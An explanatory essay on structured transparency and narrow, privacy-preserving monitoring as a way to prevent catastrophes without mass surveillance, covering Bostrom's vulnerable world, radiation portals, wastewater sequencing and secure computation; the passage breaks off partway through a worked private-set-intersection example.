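# Structured transparency and privacy-preserving monitoring as ways to prevent catastrophe without overriding rights

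## The conflict between privacy rights and catastrophe prevention, and the proposed way out

Structured transparency arranges the flow of information so that specified parties learn specified facts for specified purposes and nothing more. In a secret ballot, for example, election officials learn how many votes each candidate received without anyone learning how a particular person voted. Some researchers in cryptography, AI governance and philosophy have proposed applying the idea to security monitoring, so that a government could discover that someone is preparing a mass killing while learning almost nothing about anybody else.

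Many people hold that privacy is a right that a government may not override just because doing so would make the public safer on balance. But if technology one day gives individuals the power to kill millions, a government that respects this right in the usual way may be unable to stop them.

### The case for preventive policing

The best-known statement of the conflict is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and no ball can be put back. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation very likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as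 the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

His main illustration is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and this is partly why only nine states have such weapons. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No single person could destroy civilization this way, but hundreds of people, acting separately and for their own reasons, might each destroy a city.

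Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would do such things even if they would suffer greatly for it. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or more than eight thousand in a world of eight billion. The figure is a guess, but the argument holds even if it is much too high, because one in a hundred million would still be eighty people.

He settles on surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails because other scientists will rediscover the method. Controls on materials can work for plutonium but would not for glass and batteries. Deterrence works only on those who fear punishment, and some people who would cause a catastrophe do not. Halting research everywhere would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation, although he favours holding back particular lines of work, such as laser enrichment of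 uranium.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual, the number of people willing to use such a weapon, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing users a new weapon would need to devastate civilization. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, the number needed is as likely to be about one as about ten or a hundred. Halving the number of willing people moves us down that scale by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. This removes roughly a tenth of the plausible range if it covers three orders of magnitude, or a twentieth if it covers six.

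That leaves extremely effective preventive policing, by which he means the ability to intercept, with very high reliability, anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Whether a state could do this depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. The last condition matters most here, because monitoring can be narrow only if the dangerous activity has some feature that harmless activity lacks, and we don't know what that feature is for a threat nobody has foreseen.

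To show what intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software flags something suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

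To protect privacy, the tag's software blurs intimate body parts. It can also mask faces and name tags, revealing them only when an investigation needs them. Automated checks and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse. Although many existing camera systems lack such safeguards, few readers have found them reassuring. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) remarks that freedom tags and freedom officers seem to come straight out of Orwell.

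Bostrom describes this scenario without recommending it, and states that he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against such surveillance. He warns that despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and that people who believe everything is on the record may become guarded and conventional. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for stronger policing, but that this reason is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and other reasons may outweigh it. He also says it supports only a capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. A device that could detect only those acts would therefore serve his argument as well as the freedom tag does.

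Mass surveillance may also fail to reduce the danger. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that membership in the apocalyptic residual is not fixed. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of its members, so expanded policing, even when well meant, could create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković takes this mechanism from a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so it is still a hypothesis, and the size of the effect has not been measured. Still, a narrow monitoring system would presumably frighten and provoke fewer people, which gives even someone who cares only about prevention a reason to prefer it.

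### Why the argument seems to force a choice

Consequentialists judge a choice by the state of affairs it brings about. Deontologists typically hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). A side-constraint is a right of this kind, which limits what anyone may do to a person even for a better overall result. The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended such rights by appeal to the separateness of persons, and the Encyclopedia's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* reconstructs his reasoning. A person may accept pain at the dentist for their own later benefit. But when a government imposes a loss on one person to benefit another, the loss and the gain fall on different people, and no larger social being comes out ahead. Threshold deontology softens this view. Rawling's *Deontology* describes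 a threshold constraint as a prohibition on a kind of act that holds only up to a certain point, which its defenders generally set very high.

Suppose that a state can stop the apocalyptic residual only by watching everyone, and that watching everyone violates their rights. If those rights are absolute side-constraints, the state must refuse and accept the risk, even though a mass murder would violate more rights than the surveillance, because a side-constraint forbids committing a wrong even to reduce the total number of such wrongs. If the rights have thresholds, the state may watch everyone once the expected harm is large enough, and it is hard to imagine a threshold higher than the death of 15 per cent of humanity.

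The threshold view fits this case badly because its stock examples involve a known and imminent disaster. A black ball may not exist, and Bostrom's surveillance would have to be ready before anyone knew whether one did. A threshold deontologist would then have to say how probable the disaster must be to justify overriding rights, and how many years the override may last if nothing happens. Nearly all the people whose rights the state overrode would never have planned an attack. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

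The dilemma depends on the premise that finding the few people who pose a threat requires learning about many other people. Structured transparency is an attempt to make it possible to find those few without learning about everyone else.

### The bag and the dog

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, explained the idea in a 2018 talk with the example of a police officer and a bag that may contain a bomb. Without any tools, the officer must either open the bag and see everything the owner is carrying, or leave it closed and not find out whether there is a bomb. An officer with a sniffer dog can search the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is perfectly accurate, its response reveals whether the bag contains a bomb and nothing else about the contents.

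Using a dog also makes the officer more accountable. The owner can see that the officer used a dog instead of rifling through the bag, and can hear whether it barked, so the officer cannot easily lie about the result. Garfinkel describes a second trade-off, between security and accountability. Police forces often keep their methods secret, arguing that publicity would help people evade detection, but secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether the methods are fair or accurate. The dog avoids this trade-off too, because knowing how it works, as everybody does, doesn't change how a bomb smells.

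Real dogs make mistakes, and each false bark exposes the contents of an innocent person's bag, so how well the method protects privacy depends on its accuracy. Courts have also disagreed about whether a sniff counts as a search. Still, the example shows that how much privacy a society must give up for a given level of security depends on its tools. Garfinkel used it to criticise the surveillance debate, which he thought focused on managing the trade-off and neglected ways to reduce it. The debate also often assumed that analysing data requires collecting it, although cryptographers had already shown that it does not.

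Bostrom raises the same possibility near the end of his paper, while discussing when to build a surveillance system. Waiting until a specific danger appears could leave too little time, because a reliable system would take many years to build and a dangerous result could spread within hours or days of publication. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He illustrates the serious risk of doing so with compulsory home cameras that police may activate only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed the law for years, the cameras would still be there when someone worse took office. He calls such a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it that way.

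Structured transparency is meant to lower that risk. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would receive only the information she legitimately needs, with names and other details removed where possible. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job very well and is also "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. He adds that a careful system begun in calm times might even reduce the danger of totalitarianism, if it prevented a worse system from being started in a panic.

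Nielsen goes further and wants "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people enjoy today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, mathematical where mathematics applies and institutional elsewhere. He is hopeful because governments have designed surveillance poorly so far, usually with little outside oversight and rarely with work divided among parties who have different motives. This suggests that surveillance can be improved, but not that it can meet his definition, and he does not offer a design.

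### Five parts of an information flow

Andrew Trask and co-authors supplied a vocabulary for such designs in 2020. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include both Trask and Garfinkel, restated and slightly extended it. The paper builds on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. According to this theory, people care less about keeping information secret than about whether it flows in ways that suit the setting. A patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about an illness, but does if the doctor tells the patient's employer. Contextual integrity supplies the standard for judging whether a flow is appropriate, and the technical tools enforce that standard. The standard is clearest where a society has settled norms, as in medicine or education,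 but there are none yet for a device that watches the whole population for signs of a weapon.

Several problems make it hard to keep an information flow within its limits. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can usually pass it on or put it to another use, and the sender can do little to stop them. The bundling problem is that sharing one fact often means revealing others. A driving licence shows a barman that a customer is old enough to drink, but it also shows the customer's name and address. The customer cannot cut out the date of birth and show only that, because the barman needs the rest of the card to verify the date. Bluemke and colleagues add the edit problem, which is that a recipient cannot tell whether somebody altered the information before sending it.

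The traditional remedy for all of these problems is a trusted third party, such as an auditor or regulator. This creates the recursive oversight problem, because the third party then knows more than anyone else and someone has to oversee it.

The framework divides the solution into five parts.

**Input privacy** means that someone can process information without being able to read it. It is the main defence against the copy problem, because people cannot copy data they have never seen. The simplest method is to analyse the data on the device that gathered it and send out only the answer. Another uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that can show outsiders which program it is running. Secure computation lets several parties compute an agreed result from their data without showing the data to anyone. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency*, a teaching text from a non-profit that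 develops such software, illustrates this by splitting the number 5 into −1 and 6 and giving one share to Alex and the other to Bob. Neither share reveals the original number, but each of them can double his share, giving −2 and 12, which add up to 10, twice the hidden number. Real systems draw the shares at random from a very large range and run long programs in this way, which requires many messages between the parties.

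**Output privacy** means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to facts that the result should not reveal. Input privacy does not guarantee this. OpenMined imagines a thousand students whose average age is 27. An organizer repeats the survey without one of them and gets 26.98. The organizer has seen nobody's answer, yet subtraction shows that the missing student is about 47. (The original text says 20, which is a slip.)

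Differential privacy prevents such reconstruction by adding random noise, and measures the protection with a number, ε. Including one person's record can multiply the probability of any given result by at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so taking part adds very little risk for that person. If ε is 20, a value that OpenMined uses when explaining privacy budgets, the factor is nearly half a billion, and the guarantee gives almost no protection. Privacy losses also add up over repeated questions, so a data holder has to set a total budget and refuse to answer once it runs out.

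Differential privacy works well for statistics, such as the spread of a disease through a city, but poorly for finding a bomber. It guarantees that no single person's data changes the output much, and a threat detector is useless unless one person's data can do so. In a monitoring system, it is best used for published figures, such as how often the system raises an alarm and in which districts. The search itself needs other kinds of output privacy, chiefly strict limits on what an alarm contains.

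**Input verification** lets a recipient confirm that information is genuine and comes from the right source. Digital signatures do this for whole documents. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can do it for a single attribute. The customer could use one to show the barman that a licensing authority has certified her as over eighteen, without revealing her name, address or exact date of birth.

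**Output verification** lets people check that the computation they agreed to was the one that ran. Ordinarily an auditor must read the accounts to look for fraud, which creates the recursive oversight problem. Combined with input privacy, output verification would let the auditor run an agreed test on accounts she cannot read and be sure that the test ran correctly. Much of the hope for accountable surveillance depends on this combination, because outsiders could then oversee those conducting the surveillance without seeing the private data themselves.

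**Flow governance** concerns who may change the arrangement, including its other guarantees. An old-fashioned example is a safe-deposit box that opens only with two people's keys. The digital equivalent is a threshold key, which is split among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. Bluemke and colleagues consider flow governance satisfied when everyone with standing has guarantees that the flow will keep to its intended use, but they do not settle who has standing.

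The parts depend on one another. With perfect input privacy but no verification, the police would have no reason to believe an alarm, and the public would have no way to check the system.

*Security without Dystopia*, by Eric Drexler, the engineer who suggested the name "structured transparency", is more practical and lists controls that designers can combine. A query limit caps how many questions investigators may ask, so they cannot follow a whole population one person at a time. A query filter blocks prohibited kinds of questions. Time windows can open recent data for an urgent threat and seal older records, or delay access so that overseers can review events later. Redaction removes identities until someone with the proper authority restores them. Multi-key permission requires several parties to agree to a sensitive step, and overseers can withdraw permission after an abuse.

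Drexler also sketches how these might fit together to detect hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism. AI systems inside a sealed environment read rich sources of data and follow any clue, but may report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about that case, and may ask more if the evidence is strong, much as with a subpoena. The query limits apply only to the investigators, and the software can read everything. This requires much more trust than using a sniffer dog, which never learns what else is in a bag, because the sealed environment holds everyone's data. *Security without Dystopia* names complexity, reliability and trust as the open difficulties, and all three grow with the size of the system.

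### The freedom tag against the five parts

Bostrom did not design the freedom tag as an example of structured transparency, a framework that came later. Comparing the tag with the framework's five parts is still useful for examining how far its visible privacy protections go.

| Part | What the freedom tag offers | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Encryption covers the upload; the operator's software then interprets everything, though people see only flagged feeds | Partly |
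| Output privacy | Blurred bodies and optional masking of faces and names; the officer still sees and hears the whole scene | Partly |
| Input verification | Wearers may not remove the tag, but nothing shows that footage is genuine or complete | No |
| Output verification | Software and human overseers watch the officers; wearers cannot check what the system looks for | Only for insiders |
| Flow governance | No stated rule on who may change the list of suspicious activities | No |

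Most of the protections are near the top of the table, and they are weaker than they sound. Encryption in transit keeps out eavesdroppers but not the operator, who needs the readable feed to analyse it and could store a copy. Blurring also does little to solve the bundling problem. If the software wrongly suspects someone of building a bomb in the kitchen, an officer still hears the conversation there, whereas the dog would have revealed only whether the room contained explosives.

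The lower rows contain most of what makes the scenario frightening. The people who check the officers work inside the same system, so a wearer can't know whether yesterday's definition of suspicious activity still applies. Because nobody outside the system has a key, a new government could rewrite that definition on its first day in office, which is the danger Bostrom warns about with standby systems.

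The tools above could greatly improve the tag. The device could analyse its recordings itself and discard them within seconds. An alarm could contain a signed statement that the device had detected a particular kind of threat, without the video. Outside auditors could verify which program every tag was running, and opening a feed could require keys from a court, an independent inspector and the police. On paper, these changes would make the tag much more like the dog. But everyone would still wear a camera and a microphone around their neck, and only software and the key-holders' good faith would prevent a return to the original system.

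Even if all of this worked, Trask and his co-authors acknowledge that enforcing a flow precisely does not make it a good one. In their example, someone trains an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, protects each individual's record with differential privacy, and then uses the results to manipulate those people against their own interests. They call the tools morally agnostic and say that one must always ask for whom a flow is ideal. The redesigned tag could report only bomb-making. If the key-holders agreed to a different list, it could just as reliably report attendance at a forbidden church instead, and the auditors would still confirm that every device was running the approved program.

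## Sensors that can register only one kind of danger

A carbon monoxide alarm contains a chemical cell that produces a current when exposed to the gas, and a circuit that sounds a buzzer when the current gets too high. It has no microphone or camera, so nobody can use it to learn which church the residents attend. The redesigned freedom tag lacked this protection, because only replaceable software limited what its cameras reported.

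The alarm physically cannot take in private information, so nobody can leak that information or hand it to a court. The tag's limits come from policy, which means the information is within reach but a law or software stops people from using it. A government can still get around a physical limit by installing different instruments, but replacing millions of devices is slow and conspicuous, whereas a software update may be quick and hard to notice.

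### Christiano's proposal to monitor equipment

In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes monitoring dangerous equipment and leaving people alone. He agrees with Bostrom that society would have to change a great deal to cope if one person's share of humanity's resources became enough to destroy the world.

Christiano divides technology into "light" and "heavy". Light technology is, by default, anything an individual or small group could easily obtain when he was writing, with exceptions such as certain biological materials. People may use it without being monitored. Everything more advanced is heavy. Individuals may own heavy technology but may have physical access to it only under monitoring. Nobody may use it to cause unacceptable destruction or to undermine the system that enforces these rules. A factory, for example, would operate under surveillance,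 and its owner could make anything that didn't violate either prohibition.

The line is drawn there because the world has so far survived people's free use of light technology. Someone with only light technology is in roughly the position of a terrorist today. To do more without using monitored equipment, they would have to develop advanced technology secretly and in parallel with the rest of society, which takes more coordination than terrorist groups have managed. The system does not monitor homes or conversations. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biology alone, in which a few closely monitored companies could synthesize DNA as a service so that nobody else needs to buy a synthesis machine.

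Christiano accepts that his scheme would give states an effective monopoly on heavy technology and would eventually make armed resistance impossible. He expects states to gain much of this advantage anyway as AI improves, and he considers the scheme the best of several bad options. The scheme would also be expensive to run, because someone has to understand what each machine is about to do before allowing it.

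Computers are hard to monitor for only one kind of danger. A commenter on Chris Leong's online post *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (2020) argued that governments could track DNA equipment much as they track guns, through records of sales and licences. The commenter did not expect this to work for cyberweapons, because almost any computer can run one and nearly all computer owners are harmless. Monitoring computers would also expose their owners' private lives to the government. Leong replied that limited tracking works decently for guns, but he suspected it would stop working once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions.

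Christiano's proposal mainly limits where surveillance happens. It does much less to limit what surveillance records there, because an inspector checking whether a factory is making something destructive may need to know about everything it makes. The proposal also depends on light technology staying fairly safe, so it would not help in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

### Radiation portals at borders

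Plutonium and enriched uranium are easier to monitor narrowly, because they are rare and emit radiation. A radiation portal monitor has sensor panels on either side of a traffic lane, according to the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (2022). The panels count the gamma rays and neutrons that reach them as a vehicle drives through. If the count exceeds a threshold, an alarm alerts a US Customs and Border Protection officer, who sends the vehicle for secondary screening. Officers there must identify the material or device that caused the alarm and assess the threat. They can use a handheld instrument that, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, identifies specific radioactive substances, including those in nuclear weapons, medicine and industry.

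If there is no alarm, the officer learns only that the radiation was below the threshold. Letters and religious books in the boot don't affect the count. This is about as close as any large system comes to Garfinkel's sniffer dog.

But many harmless things are radioactive too. Tile and granite can set off the portals because they may contain natural uranium and thorium, and an officer has to resolve every such "nuisance alarm". The United States had about 1,300 portals in 2016, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2016), which installed them.

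Medical patients also set off the alarms. *The Response of Radiation Portal Monitors to Medical Radionuclides at Border Crossings* (2006) estimates that about one American in 2,600 carries a detectable amount of a radioactive drug. Nearly all the procedures responsible are diagnostic scans. If patients travel as often as everyone else, about ten of them will pass through a crossing that handles 26,000 Americans a day. To clear the alarm, an officer must establish that the traveller has recently had a scan or treatment, which is private medical information irrelevant to smuggling. Even a sensor that measures only one thing can therefore expose a secret if the secret and the hazard produce the same signal.

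Better settings reduce the number of these intrusions. The laboratory developed an algorithm that ignores low-level radiation, and Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016) reports that alarms fell by an average of 78 per cent at seaports and 44 per cent at land crossings, a total of more than 230,000 fewer alarms. The panels had not changed, so policy determines how many people a portal stops, within the limits of what it can physically measure. A threshold that spares more patients may also let a weaker source through. Newer equipment has not removed the problem. Customs officials told Congress's auditors that replacement portals had produced more nuisance alarms in tests than planned, according to the trade publication HSToday.

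The portal's main weakness is shielding. Enriched uranium emits fairly weak gamma rays, and a modest thickness of lead absorbs most of them. Customs services therefore X-ray cargo to look for suspiciously dense objects, but an X-ray image also shows the outlines of everything else in the container. Detecting what the portal misses thus requires a much less private sensor. Smugglers can avoid both sensors by crossing the border away from official crossings.

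### The network that detects nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never come into force, but its monitoring network has been operating for years. The full design has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and about nine-tenths of these are running. The stations use four methods:

| Type of station | Number planned | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
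| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Air-pressure waves too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at about half the stations, radioactive xenon gas |

The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. Software there looks for signals at several stations that could have come from one event, and uses the differences in arrival times to work out when and where it happened. Analysts then check the results. An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. An explosion therefore usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose first, compressional waves are equally strong. Seismic data can show that something exploded, but only radioactive debris or gas can prove that the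 explosion was nuclear.

The centre sends the data and its bulletins to the states that have signed the treaty, and each state judges for itself whether an event was a test. Because many governments receive the same readings, no one government could easily invent a test or conceal one.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from the first in October 2006, at magnitude 4.1, to the last in September 2017, at magnitude 6.1. In 2006, when the network was far from complete, more than twenty seismic stations recorded the explosion, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon that matched it. The 2009 test was larger, but no station found any xenon from it. About 55 days after the February 2013 test, a station in Japan detected xenon. Seismic detection has therefore been reliable, but proof that a blast was nuclear has depended on whether gas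 escaped and which way the wind blew.

The designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and in many regions the network can detect smaller ones. A state could try to hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which in theory can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about seventy. The network also cannot detect the design or assembly of a bomb, or the use of a proven design that needs no test. It raises almost no questions of personal privacy, because although seismometers also record earthquakes, mine blasts and passing lorries, they record nothing that would identify a person.

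### Sequencing sewage for new pathogens

A person infected with a new virus often sheds some of it into the sewer, even if they never see a doctor. Most sewage monitoring looks for particular pathogens with PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. *Metagenomics*, by the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, compares PCR to a word processor's search function because it looks for one specific "word". Chemistry limits what the test can detect about as tightly as physics limits a portal, and the test is cheap and fast. But health officials must know which sequence to look for, so the test is no use against a virus that nobody has described.

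Metagenomic sequencing does not test for a preset list of targets. A laboratory extracts the genetic material from a sample, reads a very large number of short fragments, and compares them with databases of known organisms. SecureBio's detection team, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, does this in the United States through a network called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents 1,206 CASPER samples collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025.

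Most samples go through two preparation methods that focus on viruses but are otherwise untargeted, and the laboratory typically sequences about a billion read pairs per sample. The Nucleic Acid Observatory searches the results for known pathogens and for signs of genetic engineering, such as a fragment that begins like a familiar virus but continues with a sequence that doesn't belong in it. The team also releases much of the data publicly.

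How early wastewater sequencing could catch a pandemic depends on how much of the virus reaches the sample. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Predicting virus relative abundance in wastewater* defines a measure called RA(1%), the fraction of reads that come from a virus when 1 per cent of people have it, or when 1 per cent caught it that week. Suppose the weekly figure is one in ten million, analysts need 100 reads to notice the virus, and infections double every week. A site that sequences a billion reads a week will then have 100 reads of the virus when about 1 per cent of the local population has been infected. If the virus is ten times scarcer in sewage, the site will reach 100 reads when about 10 per cent has been infected, roughly three weeks later.

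Spending more on sequencing can make up for the second virus's scarcity. If a billion reads cost $1,000, a round figure for illustration, weekly sequencing to catch both viruses at 1 per cent would cost $52,000 a year per site for the first and $520,000 for the scarcer one. Staff, sampling and shipping would be extra.

Nobody knows in advance which of these cases a new virus will resemble. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined data from four sequencing studies with public-health estimates for 11 viruses, in a paper that SecureBio says was published in *The Lancet Microbe*. They found large differences between studies even after accounting for how many people were infected, and they attribute much of this to local sewers and laboratory methods. A laboratory can greatly improve its sensitivity by using molecular probes to capture viruses on a chosen list. Grimm and colleagues warn that this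 may make it less sensitive to unexpected viruses, which are the main reason for sequencing everything.

The source of the sample also matters. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes work with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Ginkgo Biosecurity. Travellers are an obvious group to sample because they can carry a new pathogen between continents within a day. But McLaren notes that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the viruses than on who is sampled.

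Every delay after sampling lets the outbreak grow. If infections double weekly and it takes a week to ship, sequence and analyse a sample, a virus that was detectable at 1 per cent will have infected 2 per cent by the time anyone knows about it. With a three-week delay, it will have infected 8 per cent. These percentages apply only to the places sampled, and with 27 sites, a virus could spread widely in other cities before anyone detects it.

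### From a city to a building

Untargeted sequencing captures whatever genetic material survives the preparation, including fragments of human DNA. Privacy therefore depends partly on policy, such as a rule that laboratories delete human sequences before publishing. The stronger protection is that a treatment plant mixes the waste of hundreds of thousands of people.

A simple calculation shows how much the mixing helps. Suppose that each person independently has a probability *p* of being infected, and that the test comes back positive whenever at least one of *n* people is. After a positive result, the probability that any particular one of them is infected is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ). If *p* is one in a thousand:

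| People sharing the sewer | Chance that a given person is infected, after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 50 | 2 per cent |
| 4 | 25 per cent |
| 1 | 100 per cent |

In the city, a positive result reveals nothing new about any individual, because somebody there was almost certain to be infected anyway. In a building of 50 people, it raises each resident's estimated chance of being infected about twentyfold, and in a house of four, it is close to a medical test of the family.

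Universities used sampling at this scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the virus in the sewage of one dormitory, tested the 311 people who lived or worked there, and found two infected students without symptoms. The university may well have prevented an outbreak, but the sewage result also led to a check on identifiable people. An aircraft raises the same concern, since it carries a few hundred passengers whose names the airline knows. Combining waste from several flights restores some anonymity, but then the test can't show which flight the virus arrived on.

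The same sewage sampler can produce health statistics for a city or a single household, depending only on where it is placed. Investigators can just as easily change what they test for. European researchers already measure cocaine and other drugs in city sewage, and police could take the same measurement at a single building.

### Stopping an attack or shortening the response

Of the three systems, only the radiation portal can stop an attack before anyone is hurt, because a smuggler has to move the material before using it. The test-ban network registers an explosion only after it has happened. It can still do much good through deterrence, since a state that expects other governments to notice may decide not to test, and without tests it will find advanced weapons harder to develop. But deterrence has little effect on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

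Sewage sequencing also can't prevent an attack, because a virus appears in a treatment plant only after people have caught it. But earlier detection gives a government more time to isolate cases and develop tests and vaccines. If infections double weekly, a response that begins three weeks sooner begins with an eighth as many people infected. The benefit could be greatest for a virus that spreads for months or years before causing serious illness, as HIV did, because doctors would otherwise have no reason to look for it. Hospitals might notice a fast and obviously severe disease almost as soon as sewage sequencing would.

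To prevent such an attack, someone would have to intervene before the virus existed, perhaps when the attacker ordered the DNA. A DNA order emits no radiation for a sensor to detect. Most preparations for violence also lack a distinctive physical signature. Their traces are purchases, phone calls and journeys, which appear in records that companies keep about everyone.

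## Searching private records without collecting them

Investigators usually look for a suspicious pattern in such records by obtaining a copy of everything and searching it. Secure computation would let them find the pattern without a readable copy. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that, in principle, any calculation can be done this way, and much of the work since has gone into making it efficient enough to use.

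### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Secret sharing, the method that hid the number 5 from Alex and Bob, can also combine figures from several owners. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many patients they have treated in total for a rare kind of poisoning, but none wants to reveal its own count. Each hospital splits its count into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to the count, with only the last two digits of any sum kept. It then sends one share to each of three servers, which belong to different organizations.

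| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 81 | 57 | 74 | 12 |
| Hospital B | 45 | 9 | 76 | 30 |
| Hospital C | 63 | 98 | 64 | 25 |
| Server's total | 89 | 64 | 14 | 67 |

Each server adds up the shares it has received and publishes only its total. The three totals add up to 167, which leaves 67, the correct number of patients.

Server 1 holds the share 81 from hospital A. This reveals nothing about the hospital's count, because the other two shares could bring the sum to any number from 0 to 99. Even if the operators of servers 1 and 2 compare shares, every count is still possible. More computing power would not help them, though it could eventually break most ordinary encryption.

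The servers can add shared numbers without contacting each other, but they have to exchange messages at each step to multiply or compare them. A program that makes millions of comparisons can therefore be slow.

### The tax-fraud detector that Estonia tested

Estonia's tax board estimated in 2013 that the country was losing more than 220 million euros a year in unpaid value-added tax, often because companies did not declare their sales. The government proposed that companies report their invoices for every partner with whom they did more than 1,000 euros of business in a month. Software could then compare the two sides of each trade and find discrepancies, such as a company reporting that it bought more than its supplier reported selling.

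The president blocked the law, objecting to a database with "almost all of Estonia's business secrets" in it. Companies also worried that a tax official could copy the data and take it to a job in the private sector. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection* (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, 2015) described a prototype meant to meet these objections.

In the proposed design, each company splits every figure into shares before sending it. The shares go to three servers, which the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a state registry centre would run. The servers compare sales with purchases without revealing the figures, and the tax board receives only a risk score for each company. It can then ask for detailed records of the high-risk companies. Because all three hosts must install the same analysis, the board cannot secretly run a different one.

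The board expected 80,000 companies to upload 50 million transactions a month. Bogdanov and colleagues tested their prototype on artificial data for up to 2,000 companies and estimated from this that it could process a full month's data in ten days on hardware costing about 20,000 euros. The ten-day estimate caused some concern because the board was then processing its tax returns in three days, but the developers thought they could make the system about ten times faster.

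The tax board did not adopt the prototype. The president accepted a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare, and the board kept building an unencrypted system. Its officials accepted that the encrypted version protected companies better. But the risk analysts were used to keeping their methods to themselves, and the encrypted version would have required them to agree on those methods with the other hosts, including the association of the companies under investigation. So Garfinkel's trade-off between security and accountability remained even though the cryptography worked. Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies*, an undated page by the developer, reports that a later version ran very cheaply on cloud servers, but mentions no adoption by the board.

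Estonia has used the same software on real records for a different purpose. *Students and Taxes* (2016) describes how statisticians linked ten million tax records to university records to see whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate on time. The study only had to produce statistics, so it never needed to single anyone out. Cybernetica has since designed a system for the European Union's statistical office that would let statistical agencies analyse one another's confidential data. The work included a small prototype.

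### Comparing locked lists

Investigators often need to know only which entries appear on both of two lists. A private set intersection reveals those entries and keeps the rest hidden. One way to build it is with commutative encryption. Asecuritysite's *Commutative Encryption using a Modified ElGamal Method* (2022) explains that this method lets two people each lock a message and then remove the locks in either order.

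Suppose a police force has a list of suspects, numbered 5 and 8, and an airline has a list of passengers, numbered 5 and 11. The police choose 3 as their secret key and the airline chooses 7. To lock an entry, each raises it to the power of their key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. They then swap the locked lists and lock each other's entries again.

| Entry | On whose list | After the owner's lock | After both locks |
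|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Police | 5³ → 10 | 10⁷ → 14 |
| 8 | Police | 8³ → 6 | 6⁷ → 3 |
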